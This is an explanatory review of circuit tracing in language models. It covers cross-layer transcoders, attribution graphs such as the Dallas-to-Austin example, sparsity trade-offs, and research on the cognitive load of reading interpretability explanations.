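# Making neural network circuits readable: sparsity, pruning, supernodes and the cognitive load of interpretation

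## How a circuit graph is made and why it is large

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to describe the computations inside a neural network in terms a person can follow. It typically produces a circuit, which is the part of a model's computation that produces a given behaviour, drawn as nodes and connections. Early researchers pieced circuits together largely by hand. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) described a method that computes a circuit graph for any single prompt and output, and tried it on language models from Anthropic, the AI company where most of them worked. The graphs can have millions of connections, too many to read. Researchers therefore delete nodes, merge them, or train models that need fewer of them. Any of these steps can drop something the model really does, so all of these techniques raise the question of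 how much one can remove or merge before the account becomes inaccurate.

### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. For each sequence of tokens, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. To generate text, the model adds one token to the sequence and repeats the calculation.

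Each token in the prompt is first converted to a list of numbers, its embedding. The residual stream is a running total at each token position that starts with this embedding. Each layer computes something from the current total and adds the result to it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and all the layer outputs so far. *Explorations of Selfrepair in Language Models* uses this fact to split the final stream into contributions from single components. Circuit graphs are possible for the same reason, since the parts of the sum can be listed separately.

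Most layers contain attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between token positions, so the calculation at the last word of a question can use what earlier layers computed at a name in the middle of it. The attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much each position takes from each earlier one. The MLP works within a single position. It contains many neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function that suppresses low values. The MLP then combines the results into an output. A normalisation step divides the stream by a measure of its size to keep the numbers in a workable range. After the last layer, the model computes the logits from the final stream.

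Neurons are the obvious nodes for a graph and sometimes work well enough, but most are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. This works because any one stretch of text involves few of the concepts, so overlapping ones seldom interfere with each other. However, a neuron's activity on a prompt does not show which of its meanings applies, and neurons are so often non-zero that it is hard to tell when one is active at all.

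### Transcoders

The usual remedy is to train a second, auxiliary network that re-expresses the model's activity in units with one meaning each. These units are features, and the full set of them is a dictionary. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on an open-source library for finding circuits, give the general form. From a vector of activations $h$ the dictionary computes feature activations $z$, and from these it predicts a target vector $h'$:

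$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The first matrix is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The output of $f$ is never negative. There are many more features than dimensions in $h$, often at least 32 times as many. Training rewards accurate prediction and keeps most features at zero on any given input. Researchers have found that features often correspond to recognisable concepts, although training does not require this. People or other language models label each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is active.

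When the target is the same vector as the input, the dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE describes the model's state at one point, but not how the model got from one state to the next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky and Chlenski, 2024) explains why this makes circuits hard to draw. A typical SAE feature is a combination of extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and an analyst tracing one feature back to another through an MLP would have to account for all of them. A transcoder avoids this problem because it is a sparse dictionary that predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it stands in for the MLP's whole calculation, including the nonlinearity.

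The simplest arrangement uses per-layer transcoders, one for each MLP. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output of that layer and every later one, with separate decoder weights for each. If the model carries and strengthens a concept over ten layers, one CLT feature can represent the whole process, while per-layer transcoders may need a feature in every layer.

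Write $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ for the activations of the features that belong to that layer, and $y^{\ell}$ for the true output of the MLP there. The CLT then computes

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise gives zero. The second equation sums the contributions to the MLP at layer $\ell$ from active features at that layer and all earlier layers.

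Anthropic's researchers trained all the layers of the CLT together, on the sum of two losses. The first measures how badly the CLT reconstructs the MLP outputs:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2$$

The second penalises activity:

$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c \cdot \lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

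Here $N$ is the number of features per layer, and $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ concatenates all the decoder vectors of feature $i$. The hyperbolic tangent rises from zero and levels off at one, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty roughly counts active features. The factor for decoder size prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking every activation and enlarging the decoders to match, which would leave the outputs unchanged. The constant $c$ sets how soon the curve levels off, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favors sparsity over accuracy.

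In an online discussion, Lange argues that this penalty favours solutions in which a CLT skips steps that the original model carries out in its middle layers.

### From replacement model to local replacement model

A researcher can use a trained CLT to build a replacement model. It runs like the original, including attention, except at the MLPs. At each layer, the researcher computes the CLT features from the residual stream as it enters the MLP, then replaces the MLP's output with the sum of what the features of that layer and all earlier layers contribute to it.

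The substitute is imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of up to 10 million features on a small 18-layer research model called 18L, and of up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest CLTs had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% on 18L and 21.7% on Haiku. The 18L replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was demanding because it used only tokens that 18L predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, and because one bad reconstruction at any point can spoil the result. Errors also build up, because the CLT learned from the original model's activations, but in the replacement model its later layers receive input that earlier reconstructions have already distorted.

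A replacement model that agrees with the original only half the time is not accurate enough to explain what the original does on a particular prompt. *Circuit Tracing* therefore builds a local replacement model, which is specific to one prompt. This model also substitutes CLT features for MLPs, but it fixes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at the values the original model produces on that prompt. It also adds an error term at every layer and token position, equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction.

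After these changes, every activation and logit matches the original model's exactly. The error terms guarantee this match. Even with a useless dictionary it would be exact, because the error terms would carry the whole computation. The match is therefore not evidence that the features are good or that the two models compute the output in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. To test whether the mechanisms also agree, researchers have to perturb both models and compare the results, or perturb the original and check whether it responds as predicted from the features.

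### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model at work on its prompt. It has four kinds of node:

- Output nodes stand for candidate next tokens. The method takes the most likely ones until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.
- Feature nodes stand for active CLT features. A feature that is active at three token positions gives three nodes.
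- Embedding nodes stand for the tokens of the prompt.
- Error nodes stand for the part of each MLP output that the CLT fails to reconstruct.

Embedding and error nodes have only outgoing edges, so nobody can trace what influenced an error node, even when it contributes a great deal to a feature.

An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

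where $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight between the two features. Nobody will find this weight stored anywhere in the original model, hence "virtual". To compute it, one takes what the source writes into the stream, follows it along every linear route to the place where the target takes its input, and measures how well the result lines up with the target's encoder vector. The routes run straight up the residual stream or through attention heads, whose patterns are now constants. In full,

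$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

where $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of the two features. The matrix $J_{\ell \to \ell_t}$ collects all the routes from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position at layer $\ell_t$, with every nonlinear part of the original model held constant. The sum over layers is there because a CLT feature writes in several places.

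These edge weights have a property that makes the graph more than a picture of what goes with what. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its pre-activation, meaning the value it has before JumpReLU applies its threshold:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

The target's input from the residual stream is a sum of embeddings, feature outputs and error terms, some of which arrive unchanged and some through attention. In an ordinary model these parts would interact, because changing one would alter the attention patterns, the normalisation and the MLPs in between. The local replacement model fixes the attention patterns and normalisation and replaces the MLPs with features and error terms, so each part arrives in proportion to its source. The target's encoder multiplies the sum by one fixed vector, which is the same as multiplying each part by that vector and adding the products. These products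 are the edge weights. The only nonlinearity left is the threshold at each feature.

One of Anthropic's graphs shows such a sum. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model 18L completes the acronym with "DAG". The interactive viewer for *Circuit Tracing* lists the inputs to a feature that promotes tokens containing "DA". The two largest come from features for the word "digital" (+0.098) and for "analyses" (+0.083). Further down are small negative entries, including −0.020 from a feature for short acronyms. The sum is exact, but its third-largest term (+0.071) comes from an error node, which no one can interpret.

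Computing all the edges into a target feature takes only one backward pass through the model, starting from that feature, so the total compute grows in proportion to the number of active features. Keeping the calculation exact means leaving out how the attention pattern came about, so the graph records only what attention carried from one position to another.

### The Dallas example

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which has since become the standard illustration. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A model might do the same, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from its training data. Both would produce the same output, so telling them apart requires looking inside the model.

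The attribution graph contains both a chain of steps through Texas and a shortcut that skips Texas. In the chain, features for Dallas, with some help from features for the word "state", activate a group of features for Texas. In parallel, features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which raises the probability of naming some capital city. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both push towards Austin, partly through direct effects on the output and partly through a group labelled "say Austin", whose features promote that token. The shortcut is a direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin". Each group stands for several features that the authors merged by hand because they play a similar role on this prompt.

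All this describes the local replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on Haiku itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time, setting each feature to a negative multiple of its original value, and observed the other groups. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas features and "say Austin" but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left Texas mostly unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

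Swapping Texas for California is a more telling test. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and collected the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on the shortcut, swapping the state should have made no difference. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to such changes in the output. Their interventions force some of the effects between features to agree with the graph, so agreement in those effects is weaker evidence.

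The researchers chose the Dallas example because it is a favourable case. They report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### How large the graphs are

The Dallas diagram has a handful of boxes and arrows, but the graph behind it is much larger. In the March 2025 papers, the CLTs with the largest dictionaries averaged 88 active features per token position on 18L and 235 on Haiku. The Dallas prompt has ten tokens if each word and the colon count as one, so at Haiku's average its graph would have about 2,350 feature nodes.

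The edges are a bigger problem than the nodes. An edge can run only from an earlier layer to a later one, and only from the same or an earlier token position. If the features are spread evenly over layers and positions, about a quarter of all ordered pairs meet both conditions, or roughly 1.4 million possible edges for the Dallas prompt. Most of these edges exist, at least weakly, because all features write to and read from the same residual stream, and two vectors in it are hardly ever exactly perpendicular. Almost any permitted pair therefore has a nonzero virtual weight. Keeping few features active limits the number of nodes but does not stop those nodes from connecting to one another. As Hanna and colleagues note, the number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the input, and the number of pairs grows with the square of that length.

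Ameisen and colleagues also found in practice that a graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. A small part of the graph usually accounts for most of the significant paths from input to output, so they prune the rest. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which they consider too many to interpret at once.

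## What cognitive load means for someone reading a circuit

Ameisen and colleagues call managing cognitive load one of the fundamental challenges of interpretability. They say their method reduces this load in four ways: sparse features give the graph fewer nodes, pruning keeps only the most important parts, the viewer makes the graph easier to navigate, and the analyst can group related features into supernodes. They admit that supernodes are a "not-very-principled" abstraction.

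Ameisen and colleagues still find the graphs slow and difficult to read, and size is only part of the reason. The concepts that interest them are usually spread over several features. A typical feature has many small inputs, so there is no short explanation of why it activated. One feature can also influence another along several paths of different lengths, sometimes with opposite signs. Suppose a feature raises another by 0.5 along one path and lowers it by 0.4 along a second. A reader who follows only the stronger path will expect an effect five times as large as the real one. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the accounts in their papers simplify even the limited part of the computation that the graphs capture.

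### Working memory and chunks

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on working memory, which holds the small amount of information a person is using at the moment. The educational psychologist John Sweller developed the idea in the 1980s to explain why some ways of presenting a problem make it harder to learn from. George Miller had argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items at once, and Nelson Cowan later put the number closer to four.

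An item can be a chunk, meaning several pieces of information that a person treats as one. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the string CIAFBINSA. Someone who recognises the three American agencies in it has three things to remember instead of nine letters. Supernodes rely on the same effect. The reader of the Dallas graph can think about "Texas" instead of several separate features, provided the label is accurate and the reader knows what it covers.

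Sweller distinguished between the load that comes from the material itself and the load that comes from how it is presented. The load from the material depends largely on how many elements a person must consider together. A student can learn foreign words one at a time, so a long vocabulary list need not be overwhelming. Grammar is harder because the words in a sentence depend on one another.

The same distinction applies to circuits. Any accurate account of the Dallas example has to include both the chain through Texas and the shortcut, so the load of following both is due to the computation. If the interface scatters the Texas features across the screen, the extra effort is due to presentation, and a better layout would remove it without losing anything.

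Other cases are harder to classify. One of the Texas features in that graph is active on text about law and government in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues consider its legal side irrelevant to this prompt but possibly important on others. Merging it with the other Texas features therefore makes this graph easier to read but could hide a real difference in others. They also find that a large share of the active features on most prompts are "boring". In addition problems, for example, many features indicate only that the text is about numbers, or make the model more likely to output some number. These features are necessary, but they don't show how the model arrived at the particular number.

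Nobody seems to have tested how far the psychology of working memory applies to reading circuits. Psychologists usually measure the limits of working memory by asking people to remember items without notes, but someone reading a circuit has the graph on a screen, can label it and can study it for hours. So neither seven nor four is an upper limit on the number of nodes in a readable graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports an average of 6.6 groups per graph, with about five features each, in 15 hand-annotated graphs. This is close to Miller's number, but it could equally reflect how many distinct steps the prompts required. Lage and colleagues make a similar point about machine-learning explanations in general, which is that psychology gives a reason to keep them small, but experiments are needed to find out how small they should be.

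### Why features have to make sense one at a time

Ameisen and colleagues want each feature to be understandable independently so that nobody has to think about all of them at once. Chris Olah, a co-author of their paper, had made the underlying argument earlier. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a neural network to a computer program that someone has to reverse-engineer without the original source code. His argument has five premises:

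1. A network has too many possible inputs for anyone to study its behaviour case by case. The volume of the input space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.
2. Ordinary programs also have too many possible inputs, but people can understand them because the code is a finite description of what they do. A network's parameters are a finite description too.
3. A parameter describes how earlier activations affect later ones, so one can only understand it by knowing what those activations represent. In the same way, the statement `y = x + 5` means little to someone who does not know what x and y stand for.
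4. The activations form a vector with very many dimensions, so the problem of the first premise returns.
5. A computer's memory also has very many dimensions, and programmers cope by dividing it into variables that they can understand separately.

Olah concludes that people must divide a network's activations into parts they can understand independently. For example, 20 on-or-off features have about a million possible combinations. Someone who can interpret each feature separately needs to learn 20 meanings, while someone who can only interpret whole combinations might need to learn a million.

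One objection to the first premise is that real images and texts occupy only a small part of the input space. Olah was once invested in this approach, but he now thinks that even this part has too many dimensions. In almost any photograph, for example, an arbitrary object could enter from any side. He allows some exceptions. A toy network with few inputs is small enough to understand completely, and in transformers with attention but no MLPs, linearity makes it possible to describe every operation in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. One can also study a network only near a single input, as saliency maps do when they highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output.

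An attribution graph is similarly limited to one prompt, but it still has the problem because its feature labels come from other texts. The labels are useful only if each feature keeps roughly the same meaning across texts.

Olah argues that separate variables make it possible to understand a large system, and that modularity makes it easier. Many people think modularity matters more, because breaking a system into small modules is the obvious way to understand it. A program written as one giant function would be difficult to follow, but Olah finds the prospect of a program whose memory has no coherent variables "terrifying".

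If the argument is right, features must be understandable independently of one another, but that may not be enough. A reader who understands every node can still lose track of how hundreds of them interact. Olah does not expect the work to produce a short explanation, and thinks it will be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program.

The reader also has to get each feature's meaning right. Ameisen and colleagues could check this for addition by plotting each feature's activity over every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. The plots showed that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling features from text examples alone. They had thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, because of what came next in the texts, but it was active specifically when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They expect labels to be much less reliable for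 fuzzier concepts, such as the dozens of gradations of refusal.

### Indirect measures of load

Since nobody has measured the cognitive load of reading a circuit, researchers use quantities that are easier to obtain. The simplest are the numbers of nodes and edges. Two circuits with the same number of nodes can have very different numbers of edges and routes. If twelve nodes form a chain, the circuit has 11 edges and a single route from start to finish. If they form three rows of four, with every node connected to all four nodes in the next row, it has 32 edges and 64 routes.

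Counting edges as well would reveal that difference, but not whether the labels are useful. A graph of the Dallas prompt with the four labels "place", "topic", "say a word" and "Austin" would be quick to read, but it would not show whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step, which was the reason for drawing the graph. A graph with more nodes and more specific labels would show this but take longer to read.

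Ameisen and colleagues also use average path length, which is the average number of edges between the prompt and the output, with stronger paths counting for more. They reason that a shorter chain has fewer links to interpret, and cross-layer transcoders score better than per-layer ones. But an average can misrepresent the graph. If a direct path carries 60% of the influence and a four-step path carries 40%, the average length is 2.2, although neither path has about two steps. The longer path is probably the one the reader needs to understand.

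Paths may also be short because the graph leaves out the difficult part. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in a multiple-choice question, which year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose "(B) 1945". The graph attributes this answer mostly to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". This is easy to read, but how the model knew that 1945 was correct depends on the attention patterns, which the graph does not explain. Description length, the amount of text or code needed to state a circuit, has a similar weakness, since "The model knows geography" is shorter than any account of the route through Texas but omits the intermediate steps.

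### Annotation time and yield

The time a person needs to understand a graph is closer to what matters. Lindsey and colleagues report that, when their method works, a trained reader can often spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, though follow-up experiments can take longer. Patel and colleagues write that fully annotating a graph can take one to two researcher-hours, but they cite Lindsey and colleagues for this rather than measuring it separately. Anthropic's website gives a somewhat longer estimate of a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. These are informal estimates from people who know the method well. A newcomer would presumably take longer, since Lindsey and colleagues note that their viewer takes some time to learn.

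Annotation time can mislead too, because a quick annotation may be superficial. Patel and colleagues use a language model to group the features of a small graph for about five cents, which removes most of the manual work. But on arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier research had identified, so someone would still have to study the features to find it.

The figure of one to two hours also applies only to the quarter or so of prompts that gave satisfying insight. If the unsuccessful graphs took as long, a reader would spend four to eight hours per success. The total might be lower, because an experienced reader may quickly recognise a graph that won't give insight.

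The yield is only a rough measure, because Lindsey and colleagues say it is difficult to quantify precisely and "satisfying" is their own judgement. Some failures also have causes other than cognitive load. In one graph, for a disguised request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so nobody could have traced the model's refusal back to its source, however much time they had. Lindsey and colleagues also stress that even the successful cases reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

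### Experiments on people

Controlled experiments on simpler machine-learning models offer more direct evidence about readers. Lage and colleagues gave people sets of written rules about the food preferences or medical treatments of fictional aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing one input would alter whether a recommendation was right. The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and how often terms recurred. They measured speed, accuracy and how easy people found the rules to use.

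New concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, across the tasks and both settings. This matters for supernodes because a named group shortens the graph but gives the reader another concept to learn. The rules were far simpler than an attribution graph, though, and the researchers wrote them by hand. Lage and colleagues also cite evidence that smaller explanations are not always better. Kulesza and colleagues found that people needed fairly complete explanations to form an accurate picture of how a recommender system worked.

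*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether simplicity and transparency help people use a model well. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model. Some participants saw a model with two inputs and others a model with eight. Within each group, some could see how the model weighted its inputs, while others saw only its prediction. The two models made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

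Participants who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what the model would predict. However, they did not follow its predictions more closely than participants who saw the eight-input model as a black box, even though doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. This was true even in the first experiment, where they reported slightly more confidence in the model.

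The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Surprisingly, people who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's prediction.

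Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. In their last experiment, they showed some participants a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of transparency essentially disappeared. This fits the idea that people were too busy with the weights to notice the bathrooms, although the researchers did not measure cognitive load directly. In an unplanned analysis of the first two experiments, they also found that people who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the model and at estimating ordinary prices.

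Other factors being equal, participants in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) also did best with the simplest explanation method, ridge regression, which is a linear model that discourages large weights. Simplicity has some experimental support, but the apartment studies show that people who can predict a model may still miss its errors. Someone reading a circuit could similarly follow every arrow and overlook a large error node.

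There appears to be no published controlled study of people reading attribution graphs. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes all earlier circuit tracing as dependent on ad hoc human interpretation and proposes to automate it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) presents a way to reduce the labour of labelling supernodes. Patel and colleagues compare automatic groupings with human ones, but they use language models to do the scoring, so the comparison cannot show which groupings people understand better. Researchers could easily adapt the tasks that Lage and colleagues used, for example by showing people different versions of the Dallas graph and asking them what the model will output when someone inhibits the Texas features.

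## Sparse features: fewer active parts to read

The number of feature nodes in an attribution graph is the prompt length multiplied by L0, the average number of features active per token. The size of the dictionary has no direct effect. In Anthropic's largest CLTs, L0 was 88 out of 10 million features for 18L and 235 out of 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In both, fewer than one feature in 100,000 was active on average per token, and a reader needs labels only for the active features.

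Haiku's graphs have more nodes per token than 18L's and leave more unexplained, with a reconstruction error of 21.7% compared with about 11.5%. Raising the sparsity setting $\lambda$ makes training switch off features that improve the reconstruction by less than they add to the penalty. The graph then has fewer nodes, but what those features contributed moves into the error nodes.

Even modest errors add up when every layer depends on the features. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that in a 12-layer image classifier, substituting CLT reconstructions for the image patches in the last two layers changed 2.5% of predictions, while substituting them in all 12 layers changed 35.2%.

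A larger dictionary makes the trade-off less severe. Ameisen and colleagues found that as their dictionaries grew, error on 18L fell while L0 stayed roughly the same, and on Haiku both fell. They also trained the larger dictionaries for longer, so size was not the only cause. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied dictionary size and L0 separately on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model with 36 layers. Doubling the dictionary reduced the unexplained variance by only about 11% of its value, and doubling the number of active features reduced it by only about 9%. If the trend for active features continued, halving the error would take about 200 times as many, although the researchers tested only a fourfold range.

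### How many features, and in which layers

The penalty controls L0 only indirectly, so the same $\lambda$ can produce very different graphs. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes transcoders for two image generators, trained with the same $\lambda$. In the part of the network that processes the image, the FLUX.1[dev] transcoders had 137 to 584 active features per token. The SD3.5-medium transcoders had 867 to 2,986 and reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately. Feature activations in SD3.5-medium were about ten times smaller, so the penalty had less effect on them. Someone who compared the two sets of graphs without knowing this might wrongly conclude that SD3.5-medium performs a more complicated computation.

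An alternative called TopK sets L0 directly by keeping the $k$ strongest features and zeroing the rest. The simplest version keeps the same number in every layer. Zhuo and colleagues instead kept the strongest 360 per token across all layers combined. They compared the results on reconstruction and on two scores for how much of a graph the features explain. The completeness score is the share of important nodes' inputs that comes from features and other explained nodes rather than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence from prompt to output that travels only through explained nodes.

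| Method | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU with a penalty | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK, same number in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| TopK, total shared across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The middle layers were hardest to reconstruct. With ten active features in every layer, unexplained variance exceeded 40% in layers 15 to 19 but was below 4% in the last layer. When the layers instead shared a total number of active features, most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 and the last layer received 0.9 on average. Sharing improved reconstruction in the first 27 layers and worsened it in the last nine.

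JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more routes through the graph. Reconstruction error alone is a poor guide to how much of a graph a reader can explain. The comparison may also understate how well JumpReLU can perform, since 41% of its features had stopped activating by the end of training. In a 2025 replication of circuit tracing involving researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that poorly chosen training settings can cause features to stop activating. They got their best CLTs on GPT-2, a small older model, with JumpReLU. They also advise training with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

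Another drawback of sparse features, identified in their replication, is that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. There is evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of addition instead show separate "lookup table" features for different combinations of inputs. Each feature is easy to read, but the graphs don't show the simpler rule that covers all the combinations.

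### Shorter paths through cross-layer features

CLTs also give a reader fewer steps to follow. For one prompt containing an analogy between capitals, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders that had the same total number of features. To calculate the average, they scaled the edges entering each node so that their absolute weights added up to one, then weighted each path by the product of its edge weights.

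Much of the difference comes from amplification, where similar features activate one another in successive layers. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaces this chain with features in layer 1, so the reader doesn't have to recognise that all the steps mean much the same thing. It also avoids what Ameisen and colleagues call chain-breaking, where one transcoder in the sequence lacks the relevant feature and the reader cannot trace the path any further back.

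On another prompt, the two kinds of graph had similar completeness scores (0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for the per-layer transcoders), but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Path length could account for most of this gap. If explained nodes supply 80% of the influence at each step, about 60% remains after 2.3 steps, while at 78%, about 40% remains after 3.7 steps. This calculation is rough because the path lengths come from the capitals prompt. The advantage of CLTs may also depend on the model. In the joint replication, Lindsey and colleagues compared the two on GPT-2 with roughly equal numbers of parameters and found per-layer transcoders worse, but not dramatically so.

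The per-layer graph of the Copenhagen prompt also contains a loop that is absent from the CLT graph. Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, which starts a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce one another. Because information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, this "loop" is an alternation between the two concepts across layers. The CLT graph loses nothing by omitting it if it is an artefact of the per-layer transcoders, but if the original model works this way, the CLT graph is easier to read because it leaves out part of the mechanism. We cannot tell which is true from the two graphs alone, since both describe substitutes for the original MLPs.

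The CLT may misrepresent how the original model computes its results. Its sparsity penalty depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one vector. A feature that writes with strength 1 to nine layers has a combined decoder length of 3, because $\sqrt{9} = 3$. Nine separate features, each writing with strength 1 to a single layer, have a total length of 9. Training therefore favours one early feature even if the original model computes the result in stages. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the conference paper that sets out Lange's argument, demonstrates this in a small model of Boolean logic whose mechanism is known. The CLT reproduced the model's behaviour but replaced a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits. The paper's evidence from real language models is preliminary.

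### Are learned features necessary?

Researchers turned to learned features because early comparisons favoured them over neurons, even though training a dictionary takes a lot of compute and always introduces some reconstruction error, which using the model's own neurons avoids. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Marks and colleagues on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Circuits of about 100 SAE features explained most of the model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons.

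Ameisen and colleagues also compared neurons with transcoders. They set every neuron below a chosen activation level to zero and repeated the test at many levels. CLTs outperformed per-layer transcoders on every metric, and both substantially outperformed the best results from neurons. The researchers note that graphs built from neurons can still produce useful insights.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reached a different conclusion using Llama 3.1 8B. They returned to subject–verb agreement, with sentence pairs such as "The parents", which requires "are", and "The parent", which requires "is". For each of four sentence patterns, they selected the most important nodes using 300 pairs and tested them on 40 others. In the test, they kept the selected nodes active and set all the other candidates to their average activations. They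 then measured $m$, the logit of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one, and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate node set to its average. If the difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with every candidate averaged and 3 with the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. This tests whether the circuit recovers the output, which is a narrower question than whether a description of it matches the model's mechanism.

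Earlier comparisons had used the numbers in the MLP's output vector as "neurons". Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP, before its final matrix mixes them, and this made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest that the inner activations are more meaningful individually because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each one separately.

They also replaced integrated gradients, the usual method for ranking nodes, with one called RelP. Integrated gradients averages the gradient of the output at several points between the two sentences of a pair. It can be noisy in deep models, and their version needed ten backward passes. RelP treats attention patterns, normalisation denominators and part of each MLP's nonlinearity as constants, much as a local replacement model does. It then multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by a gradient from a single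 backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of SAE features. The researchers report supporting results on Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

They also traced a version of the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into the same six groups as in Anthropic's account. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named capitals of other states. Some neurons don't fit their group labels neatly. One in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un".

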